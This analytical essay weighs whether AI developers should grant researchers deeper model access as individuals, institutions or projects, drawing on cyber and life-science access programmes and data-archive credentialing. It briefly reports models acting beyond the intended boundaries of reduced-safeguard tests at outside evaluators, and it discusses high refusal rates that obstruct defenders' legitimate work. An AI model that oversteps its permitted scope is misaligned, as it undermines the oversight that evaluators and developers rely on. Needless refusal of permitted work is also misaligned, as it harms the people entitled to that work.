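# Should trust for AI research access attach to individuals, institutions or projects?

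## What an access scheme has to decide

Companies that develop advanced AI models let some outside researchers use or inspect those models in ways the public cannot. Most people use a leading model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the model prompts and receive its answers. The model stays on the developer's servers, behind several safeguards. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. A researcher may need some of those safeguards turned off, or may need to look inside the model. An access scheme is the developer's set of rules for who gets this access and on what terms. Every scheme depends on a choice, often unstated, about whether the developer is trusting a named person, the organisation behind that person, or the work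 they propose to do.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general approach its name. The developer lets people use a model without giving them the files they would need to copy or alter it. Some controls are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for granting access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who hopes to diagnose patients. Vetting means checking such things as a user's identity, record, affiliation, security and purpose before granting access.

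### Why researchers ask and developers hesitate

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published safety research to find out what access the work requires. Researchers had dropped some projects because they lacked a suitable model, and those who knew little about how a model was trained often could not explain their own results. Needs differed sharply by field. Testing what a model can do mostly required prompting it and reading its answers, sometimes after training it further. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often required reading and changing those workings.

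The public version of a model is poorly suited to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, because when the model refuses a task, the tester learns little about whether it could have done it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access cuts false negatives, where the capability exists but the test misses it, and that more time and context also cut false positives. Developers have their own reasons to want good outside testing. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect it against blind spots.

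Some outsiders want to use the best models in their work rather than study them. *Model access for third parties*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warns of a growing gap between what a developer's employees can use and what safety researchers elsewhere can use. Its author expected safeguards to add little to that gap compared with developers delaying models or never releasing them. But one researcher who replied called cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for their work on controlling untrustworthy models, and another reported that a current model blocked ordinary strategy research reasonably often.

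Developers limit access mainly because they fear theft and misuse. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a project that Google supported, sets out those fears after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates seven types of access against risks that range from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after the work has ended. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because it lets someone plant a hidden flaw or remove safety training. Prompting the model and reading its answers is rated among the least dangerous overall, but still "high" for one risk, the bypassing of safeguards. The ratings are expert judgement, and the paper describes them as indicative. In one actual leak, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the whole model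 ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

The problem remains even when researchers mean well. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of reduced-safeguard tests at two established outside evaluators. Developers also have limited staff time to set up the secure environment, negotiate terms and supervise the work, so even a developer that trusted every applicant would have to ration access.

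Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that allowing too much access and allowing too little both do harm. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public, but excessive caution delays safety research, perhaps during the years when models are still safe enough to study without rushing.

### The ladder of access

Access comes in tiers, and Charnock and colleagues have published the most usable description of them. They wrote it because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, fall between ordinary public use and work inside the developer.

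| Step | What the researcher can do | Published level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Prompt the public product with its safeguards on | Below AL1 |
| Fewer safeguards | Prompt a version that never had refusal training; switch classifiers off | AL1 |
| Raw reasoning traces | Read the working that the model writes out before its answer | AL1 |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the researcher's own data; see the probability it gives each possible next word | AL2 |
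| Internals | Read and change the model's internal signals while it runs; train it towards a goal of the researcher's choosing | AL3 |
| Internal systems | Work inside the developer with its own evaluations, records and staff | None |

A version of a model without refusal training is called a "helpful-only" model. It need not be any smarter than the public version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, OpenAI described its cybersecurity variant as no smarter than the standard model, only less restrictive.

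Each level also sets how much information and time the evaluator gets. At AL1 the evaluator receives details such as the model's standing instructions and the list of its safety measures, and has at least 20 business days. AL2 adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. AL3 adds the full internal reports and a longer period. In early 2026 evaluators were getting much less time in practice, as outside evaluators had received about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 methods on a closed model.

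The labels are not yet standardised. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but place raw reasoning traces at AL2, and they extend the scheme to the computing hardware on which the model runs. Two agreements for "AL1" access could therefore cover different things. The highest degree of access has no defined levels, only early trials. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the research organisation's staff work on site as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a developer. OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

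The technical depth of a request is an unreliable guide to how much trust it requires. The helpful-only model sits at the lowest published level, yet an attacker could use it immediately. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it to help with a cyberattack. By contrast, the word probabilities at AL2 can reveal the model's size and design, which matters a great deal to a competitor but very little to a criminal. So when a researcher requests fewer safeguards, a developer mostly needs to ask what the researcher intends to do. When the request is for deeper technical access, the developer also needs to ask whether the researcher can keep a secret. The developer may well want to put those questions to different parties.

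### Three units of trust

The unit of trust is whatever the access decision is about. If the unit is a person, the developer checks a named person's identity and record, and access belongs to that person. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets vetted security researchers use more permissive models, has a route for individuals.

If trust attaches to institutions, a university, company or nonprofit signs for access with the developer, chooses which of its staff use it and answers for what they do. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for example, is open to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

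If trust attaches to projects, the developer approves one piece of research with a stated purpose, methods, team and end date. The approval covers only that work, so a researcher who wants to do a second study has to apply again, however well the first one went.

Proposals for access schemes often switch between these units without acknowledgement. Bucknall and Trager recommend deeper access for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects", which combines a person and a project. Kembery and colleagues break the decision down better, into the group that receives access, the kind of access, and the part of the model concerned. But one of their groups is "research communities", which a scheme could admit as individuals, institutions or projects.

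Other proposals change the unit of trust as the stakes rise, and require more than a person's identity for the most restricted access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited models, require registration and identity for stronger ones, and reserve frontier systems for "vetted organizations and purposes". In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter likewise matches the checks to the tool's risk, from none up to project documents and institutional oversight.

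### Four jobs

Much of the disagreement about which unit is best comes from treating trust as a single decision. An access scheme has at least four functions to assign, and it can assign them to different units.

An access scheme first has to decide what qualifies an applicant for admission, using evidence available in advance, such as a passport, a publication list, a signed contract or a research plan. It then has to set the scope of the grant, which limits what the researcher may do. The scope can be as loose as a general promise of lawful use or as tight as one experiment on one model until a fixed date. A developer can know exactly who a researcher is without having set any useful limit on their work.

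An access scheme also has to decide whether to record a researcher's conduct under the name of the researcher, the employer or the project. A year of good conduct should count when the researcher asks for promotion, a move to a deeper access tier. The name on the record determines how portable that trust is, meaning whether it still counts after a change of job, project or developer. The scheme must also decide who answers for a breach, which may be use outside the agreed scope, a leak of restricted material, or access passed to someone nobody approved. Answering for a breach can mean losing access, paying damages or disciplining an employee. A project can do none of these things, since it has no money and ceases to exist when the work ends.

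Existing schemes already separate the decision about who gets access from decisions about limits and monitoring. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI vets organisations before granting access and asks for their proposed use cases to help set the limits. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) would have research institutions vouch for scientists seeking access. After that, it would monitor outputs and behaviour for misuse instead of relying on the institution's word, and it would attach consequences to both misuse and negligent oversight.

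A scheme can also leave a job unassigned. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power, and found that five to seven of them, depending on how one reads the terms, did not state who was liable for use.

A developer could sensibly admit a university, limit one of its students to a single approved project, record a good result under the student's name, and hold the university responsible for any leak. Whom the developer trusts therefore depends on what it is trusting them to do.

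### Three applicants

Three invented applicants illustrate the differences. All three want a helpful-only version of the same recent model for twelve weeks, with the classifiers off and the reasoning traces visible. They propose the same study, which would measure how often a low score on a cybersecurity test reflects a refusal and how often it reflects a lack of skill. This is an AL1 request on the published scale.

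The independent researcher has six years of public work, including the discovery of two safeguard flaws that developers confirmed and fixed. The researcher works at home on personal equipment, and no institution is able or willing to sign for this applicant.

The doctoral student works in a university lab, has one published paper and will leave in two years. The supervisor is well known in the field. The university has a security office, a legal department and a disciplinary code, but has never signed an agreement of this kind.

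The third applicant works at an evaluation nonprofit that has tested models for two developers under contract and keeps a secure facility for this work. The applicant joined four months ago and has almost no public record.

A developer that assesses only individuals will find the independent researcher easiest to approve. If it assesses only institutions, it will prefer the nonprofit and may never learn how new the nonprofit's employee is. If it assesses only projects, it will see three identical proposals and struggle to tell them apart until it asks where the model's answers will be stored and who else can open the files.

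## The case for trusting individuals

A request to an AI model rarely reveals what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the February post that launched the company's access programme for security work, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The wording would be the same whether the user wanted to fix the flaws or attack a system that runs the code. A filter that checks only the request must therefore allow both uses or block both. To tell them apart, the developer has to know something about who is asking, which is the main reason to attach trust to individuals.

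Skill also belongs to individuals. The hypothetical independent researcher would be as able to find another safeguard flaw inside a university as outside one. The evaluation nonprofit's new employee did none of the work behind its good record. An employer's name is indirect evidence about any one employee, and a developer that can examine the person's own work has better evidence.

A developer can also bar a person with little effect on anyone else. If it suspends a university because one student leaked restricted material, it cuts off every other lab there, and it may hesitate to suspend a large customer or a prestigious partner. Project approval gives even less leverage, because the threat of withdrawing it weakens as the project's end date approaches. A named researcher who expects to spend decades in the field has something to lose throughout that time.

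Because personal vetting doesn't require an employer's signature, it can admit people who have no employer. OpenAI made this a principle in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), arguing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity verification, that it could automate over time. The same post announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, numbers that a committee reading applications one at a time would struggle to handle.

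### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

The programme began on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added classifiers to detect suspicious activity, but accepted that these safeguards would sometimes obstruct legitimate security work. Individuals could reduce this obstruction by verifying their identity. A separate, invitation-only programme offered more permissive models to security researchers and teams.

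In April OpenAI added further tiers for users willing to prove they were defenders. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less and can analyse compiled software without its source code. By May there were three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with one published flaw in web software. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one for a test server but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, built the tool for the live test and ran it against a local copy.

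On 10 August OpenAI rearranged these levels into two tiers, Blue and Red, under Daybreak, its wider set of security products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The announcement came days after OpenAI delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

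Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer cyber safeguards, and Red adds specialised cyber models. The two differ greatly on the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the external screening but not the model's trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test leaves out the everyday defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends Blue, so it understates how useful Blue is to most members.

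OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a stronger cyber model on 5 November. At the end of that month, OpenAI applied these rules:

| Model | Blue (individuals and organisations) | Red (organisations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation | Fewer refusals |
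| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An individual applies for Blue through a personal ChatGPT account. Applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must first switch on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords and emailed codes with passkeys (cryptographic sign-in credentials), and register at least one physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October to do the same, a month later than OpenAI first announced.

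The identity check opens only after that. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, it covers a government identity document, "know your customer" checks like those banks run, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. The company Persona carries it out. OpenAI then considers the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to security more widely, and it may still refuse someone who has completed every step.

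For an organisation, an administrator submits the application, and once OpenAI approves it, the organisation's owner switches on access for chosen employees or software projects. OpenAI may vet an enterprise as a whole instead of checking each user's identity, which leaves part of the vetting to the employer. Red requires a further approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another on top of that. The organisation may connect to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

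Over the autumn, the organisational route came to offer more than the individual one. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few held Red as an exception. OpenAI had also said it was working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue members, but the change, when it came, applied only inside organisations that already had Red. Someone who joins as an individual therefore gets standard safeguards on Astra and on every GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 model in the table.

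OpenAI does not explain this limit, but the change in its cyber models may be part of the reason. It had presented GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than the general model, whereas it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and building attacks, which makes admitting the wrong person more dangerous. OpenAI argued publicly for vetting individuals, but it now relies on organisations for its most powerful security tools.

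Blue would give the hypothetical independent researcher only part of what the study needs. It would switch off the outside screening on some older models, but their refusal training would still make it hard to tell when a model is refusing and when it lacks the skill, which the study has to do. The programme covers defensive work on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and it is unclear whether a study of the model itself would qualify.

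### Credentials for research data

Archives that hold confidential data about people faced a similar choice years earlier. One influential proposal came from ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan. In *The Researcher Passport* (2018), Levenstein, Tyler and Bleckman argued that access rules had not kept pace with the data and were holding up good research. They wanted archives to agree on levels of sensitivity and on the minimum a researcher must show for access to each level. The team had reviewed the policies of 23 repositories, according to the university's Institute for Social Research.

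In *Researcher Credentialing for Administrative Data*, Tyler, Bleckman and Levenstein (2018) describe a system in which a central authority would verify a researcher's identity and issue a passport for certain levels of secure data. The holder of each dataset would then decide whether to issue a visa for it. Researchers would prove their identity only once, and data holders would keep control over their own material. An AI developer could likewise do one lasting check of each researcher and make a separate decision about each model.

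The passport that ICPSR runs today is well short of a credential that many archives accept. ICPSR's *What is Researcher Passport?* describes it as the archive's registration and login system, and users can sign in with a Google or LinkedIn account. With a shared passport, each data holder has to rely on someone else's check but still bears the consequences if the check was poor, which may be why such schemes are easier to design than to spread.

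The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genetic and health data, worked out a similar idea in more detail. *Registered access* (2018) sets out three stages. In authentication, users prove who they are. In attestation, they show that they meet the requirements and agree to the terms of use. In authorisation, the data holder grants them access and permission to do specific things. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (2021) places registered access, a quick check on the person, between open data, which is generally available to anyone, and controlled data, which needs tighter security.

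Registered access depends on the applicant's role, such as being a researcher, and does not require a review of each project. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* describes a scheme in which the applicant's home institution can confirm that role, and raises the possibility that a researcher with established credentials could vouch for a newcomer. AI developers could use vouching for people who have a reputation but no employer, especially if vouchers risked their own access when the newcomer misbehaved.

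All of Us, a United States government programme that collects health and genetic data from volunteers, has taken personal authorisation further. On most of the comparable government-backed platforms in *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, researchers must request the data they want. An official at their institution typically reviews the request before a data access committee decides. All of Us instead gives researchers a "data passport". According to *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024), holders do not need an ethics board to review each new project. They verify their identity, complete ethics training and accept a code of conduct, but they must also belong to an institution that has signed an agreement with the programme.

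A study of cancer survivors, *Comparative analysis of fatigue and mental health* (2026), shows how this works in practice. The University of Cincinnati had signed the agreement, and researchers verified their identities through Login.gov or ID.me. The university's ethics board also looked at the study, although the passport did not require it. All of Us trusts researchers to choose their research, but only if an institution already vouches for them, so it would turn away an independent researcher, however good their record.

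The programme also restricts researchers after admitting them. They analyse the data on its secure platform and need prior approval to publish any count of fewer than 20 participants.

These precedents support personal credentials for AI less strongly than they first appear to. A data archive worries mostly about a real researcher who is careless or who tries to identify someone in the data, so proof of training and a research role removes much of the danger. A developer whose model can write attack code also has to worry about a real security professional who means harm. Credentials have limits even for data. The Institute for Social Research's *Report details progress on new researcher credentialing system* (2018) introduced the passport against the background of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm misused the data of 87 million Facebook users. The announcement noted the public's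 surprise that data accessed by established researchers could go astray, and credentials are designed to admit established researchers.

### A screening example

How well a check works depends heavily on how rare malicious applicants are. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme, 10 of them malicious, and the check catches 80% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It would stop eight malicious people and let two in, but it would also refuse about 500 honest people. About 1.6% of the people it refused would be malicious.

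The check is still useful, because it reduces the malicious share from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 4,700 members. But a refusal is very weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, because honest applicants so greatly outnumber malicious ones. If developers shared lists of the people they had refused, more than 98% of the names would belong to honest applicants.

The developer could respond by making the check stricter, or by having staff take a second look at the people it refused. The table compares the two, again with invented numbers. The stricter check catches 90% of malicious applicants but refuses 15% of honest ones. With a second look, staff clear nine in ten of the honest people the basic check refused, but they also mistakenly clear one of the eight malicious people.

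| Version | Malicious people admitted | Honest people refused | Malicious share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 2 | About 500 | 1.6% |
| Stricter check | 1 | About 1,500 | 0.6% |
| Basic check with a second look | 3 | About 50 | 12% |

The basic check turns away about 62 honest people for each malicious one it stops. Making it stricter stops one more malicious person but turns away about 1,000 more honest ones. That could be reasonable for a model that makes a serious attack much easier, but it would be a poor choice for a tier like Blue, which completed only 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. For such a tier, the second look seems better, since it restores access to 450 people and admits one more attacker.

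OpenAI gives individuals little opportunity to have a failed verification reviewed. Some applicants get another attempt, but support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. After OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of success.

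The example also assumes that everyone applies once. An attacker who applied three times under unrelated names, with a one-in-five chance each time, would have a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of getting in at least once. An identity check is most valuable against such repeat applications. It makes extra names hard to obtain, and it makes a ban harder to evade because a new email address is not enough to get back in.

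### What happens after admission

An 80% success rate is generous for a check that mainly establishes identity. A government document can prove an applicant's name and age, and a public record can show skill, but a malicious professional may have both. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as an addition to the company's other safeguards.

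People's circumstances can also change after they gain access. A member may fall into debt, take a job with a less scrupulous firm or come under pressure from a government. Repeating the identity check every year would confirm that the same person still holds the account, but it would not reveal these changes.

Someone else may be using the account, too. Biometric Update distinguishes the check that first ties a real person to an account from the passkey that protects later logins. A physical key makes it much harder for a thief to get in with a stolen password or a fake login page, but it doesn't stop a member from lending the key to a friend or typing in the friend's requests. Even when an honest member is using the account, the model may go beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's models did at the two outside evaluators. OpenAI urges members to let an automatic reviewer examine risky actions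 before the model takes them.

Critics of identity checks conclude that what a developer monitors after admission matters more than whom it admits. *Know Your Scientist* also emphasizes monitoring. Monitoring can detect when a user's intentions change or someone else borrows their account, because either may change how the account is used. OpenAI appears to agree at least in part. It warned in April that access to its permissive models might come with limits for customers whose use it cannot see, such as those whose data it does not retain.

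Monitoring has the same problem that led OpenAI to check identities, since a single request for vulnerabilities looks the same whoever sends it. But the developer now has weeks of activity to examine, and perhaps the name of the system under attack. False alarms would still be common. If monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of the honest members in the invented example, it would produce about 95 false alarms and at most two correct alarms. The false alarms would do less damage than 500 refusals, though, because the developer could ask each member for an explanation before restricting access.

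How far monitoring can replace vetting people depends on how quickly the harm happens. A long intrusion into a company's network takes many steps, so the developer may be able to interrupt it. When one answer is enough to do the damage, monitoring detects the misuse too late, and the developer's last real chance to prevent it was when deciding whether to admit the person. Even against slower misuse, monitoring is much more effective when each account belongs to a verified person, because an anonymous user who loses one account can open another.

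## The case for trusting institutions

The people who work beside a researcher may notice that the researcher has fallen into debt or lent someone an account, which an annual identity check cannot reveal. They also see who ignores security rules and who keeps asking for files the job doesn't require, while a developer sees only documents and a record of prompts. Colleagues' knowledge is the best reason to let an institution choose who uses a model, and it matters most when a person's public record is thin. The evaluation nonprofit's new employee has published almost nothing, but the nonprofit will have interviewed this person, spoken to former employers and seen four months of their work.

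An institution can also control how its staff work. It can train them, pair newcomers with experienced colleagues, keep the model's answers on computers that block copying, and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. An independent researcher working from home cannot provide most of these controls. They matter particularly for material the developer wants to keep secret, such as raw reasoning traces, because a careless researcher can leak as much of it as a malicious one.

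An institution usually remains after any one researcher leaves. If someone discovers a leak after the doctoral student involved has graduated, the university can still investigate it, and will have assets to pay for the damage if its contract makes it liable. It can also pass an unfinished study to another student.

Reviewing institutions also lets a developer make each review more thorough. If 10,000 researchers at 200 institutions want access, a developer that reviews the institutions instead of the individual researchers can spend fifty times as long on each review for the same total effort. That leaves time to read security policies, question the staff who apply them and perhaps visit. The institutions then have to judge the individual researchers, whom they already employ or teach.

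### How delegated vetting works

Under this arrangement, the developer vets the institution and relies on it to vet its own people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of biomedical research, has long used a version of it for genetic data. Its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds individual study participants' genetic and health records, without their names. NIH releases those records only to approved researchers whose institutions sign on their behalf.

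The lead researcher on an application must hold a permanent post at roughly the level of a professor or senior scientist. They describe the planned research, choose the datasets, and name the institution's director of information technology and any collaborators elsewhere in the institution. Staff and students whom the lead researcher directly supervises also become approved users, without a separate check by NIH. The hypothetical doctoral student could therefore use the data but not apply for it. A collaborator at another university would need that university to submit its own application.

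The application then goes to the institution's signing official, an administrator with authority to bind the institution legally. The official reviews the application and submits it to NIH, and submitting it commits the institution to the terms of the Data Use Certification. A committee of NIH staff decides whether the planned research fits the consent that participants gave. NIH therefore examines the project but relies on the institution to know the people doing the research.

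Once NIH approves the request, the institution must keep the data on secure systems and away from anyone outside the approved group. It must report unauthorised sharing or a security failure within 24 hours of discovering it. Approval lasts a year. To extend it, the lead researcher files a progress report and the signing official submits a renewal. Otherwise the researcher closes the project and destroys the data. Lead researchers who change jobs cannot take their access with them, because the new employer has to submit its own application.

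NIH tightened these rules in 2025. From January, new and renewed agreements required institutions to attest that their systems met a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, or an equivalent. In April, NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China, Russia and four other countries.

NIH also wants to rely on institutions for laboratory safety. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy, would strengthen the committees that review hazardous experiments at each institution. It groups them with ethics boards and animal-care committees as the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. NIH acknowledges in the draft that carrying out the policy will take resources and guidance. A developer that delegates its vetting to institutions places a similar burden on them, and a university that has never signed such an agreement would have to build much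 of the procedure from scratch.

### Mythos and the Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions. Fable, the public version, blocks or limits risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos relaxes those limits for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can access the current Mythos model through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

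Anthropic first released Mythos in early April 2026, as a preview for about 50 invited organisations under Project Glasswing, its effort to secure widely used software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before it gained access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for the preview. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that later in June Anthropic needed the US government's approval to restore access to the next version, Mythos 5, for a small group.

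Anthropic's main stated reason for choosing these partners was the harm that an attack on them could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It withheld the model from everyone else because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse after a general release, and it knew of no other developer that had them. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so it wanted the most important software repaired first. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

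These reasons have little to do with how well an organisation knows its staff. A water company qualifies because people depend on its software, even though it may be a poor judge of its own engineers. The security requirements are closer to a test of trustworthiness, but they mainly concern whether an outsider could steal the access. OpenAI's life science programme reviews governance and biosafety controls, which comes closer to assessing whether an institution can supervise the people it vouches for.

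Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) gives a further reason for keeping the group small, arguing that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. Anthropic therefore began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products. A customer might receive a list of suggested repairs but could not ask the model for an attack. One vetted company can then serve many customers without Anthropic having to trust any of them with the model. This suits a hospital that wants its software repaired, but it would be useless to the three applicants, who need to prompt the model themselves to study it.

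Direct access has since widened. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October, all including Mythos 5.1, and invited security teams to apply for the one that suited their work. Anthropic had also listed safety testers among its priorities for expanding Glasswing, a priority that may help the evaluation nonprofit.

The Life Sciences Verification Program is the biology counterpart of the cyber programme. Fable passes requests about life science research and development to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Programme members can send those requests to Mythos, with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US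 organisations, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit more in the US and abroad. Lavinda records that standard grants in the programme last 365 days and high-risk ones about 182, so participants with high-risk access have to justify it about twice as often.

It is unclear whether a life scientist could join without an organisation. The September announcement offered Mythos 5.1 to "vetted individuals and organizations". The Mythos 5.2 page invites life sciences researchers to apply but describes those with current access as a set of vetted organisations. On the sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic promises to notify applicants if their organisation may be eligible.

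The approved organisation then handles part of the access administration itself. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the company issues a grant to the organisation as a whole. An administrator at the organisation creates a workspace (a separate area of its account), adds the approved users and attaches the grant. People outside that workspace cannot use the grant. Some programmes also have a seat cap, and if the organisation exceeds it, every assigned workspace loses access until the organisation is back within the cap.

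This procedure has stronger technical controls than dbGaP. The software enforces the cap on users immediately, whereas NIH would have to discover that a lab had let in too many people. But the instructions do not specify who approves users or what that person should check. The administrator who adds them may manage the company's software accounts and know nothing about the users' work.

Anthropic's discounted team plan for scientists puts the decision about who gets access closer to the research, with the person who supervises it. *Expanding support for scientists* requires the applicant to be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once verified, the investigator can add members of the lab. A bad choice does little harm, because the plan's initial 10,000 seats are for Anthropic's ordinary products.

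### What a respected name leaves unknown

A good institution can employ a bad researcher, and the developer may learn nothing about that researcher from the institution's name. Professional standing is also weak evidence of intent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases Anthropic disclosed in September in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Knowing that they were scientists was not enough to settle whether they meant harm, and the description does not establish that any of them did.

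The risk of misuse also depends on how many people a grant covers. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model during a grant, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case of misuse is then about 18% among 200 users (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), compared with about 0.6% for a named team of six.

| People with access | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
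| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

The difference is larger across a whole scheme. If 200 institutions each gave access to 200 people, the developer should expect about 40 cases of misuse, compared with about one if each institution gave access to six people.

An institution could argue that it vets its people well enough to justify the larger group. But to make 200 users as safe as the team of six, its vetting would have to cut each user's chance of misuse by about 97%, from 0.1% to 0.003%. An interview and two references probably wouldn't achieve that.

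Assuming that users act independently also makes large grants look safer than they are, because everyone in an institution may rely on the same administrator and network. A single stolen administrator password could expose all of them at once.

This arithmetic is an objection to any large group, even one whose members a developer admits one at a time. Two hundred individuals with personal accounts would carry the same 18% risk if they were equally likely to misuse the model. But an institutional grant grows more easily. Each new individual has to apply and pass a check, whereas an administrator can add a colleague to a workspace in a minute, perhaps only because the colleague was curious.

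Developers can remove much of that difference by making institutions name every user and explain why each one needs the model. A university that wants access for one study would then name the doctoral student, the supervisor and perhaps an engineer, and the other 197 people in the department would not get access. The developer could also check the names against its list of banned users, so that someone who lost a personal account could not regain access through an employer. These checks would take back a little of the time saved by delegating, but they require far less effort than investigating each person.

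A seat cap alone is a weaker control, because it limits how many people have access at once, not how many have it over a year. If an organisation with six seats replaced all six users every three months, 24 people would use the model in a year, and the chance of at least one case would rise from 0.6% to about 2.4%. The institution should therefore report each change of user as it happens.

Lists also go out of date when people leave or change jobs and nobody removes them. The developer can test for this with little effort by sampling. If 10 of an institution's 200 listed users no longer had a reason for access, a random check of 20 names would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. An institution that expected such a check every few months would have good reason to keep its list accurate.

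### Knowledge and incentive

Vetting works best when the person who decides knows the researcher well and stands to lose if the decision is wrong. At a university, these are often two different people. A doctoral student's supervisor knows the student but wants the study finished, and may hesitate to report a worry that would end it. The official who signs the request would have to deal with a leak but may never have met the student. The official also gains little from the research, so the easiest course is to sign whatever the supervisor sends or to leave the request unanswered, as happened with one request that Lavinda traced.

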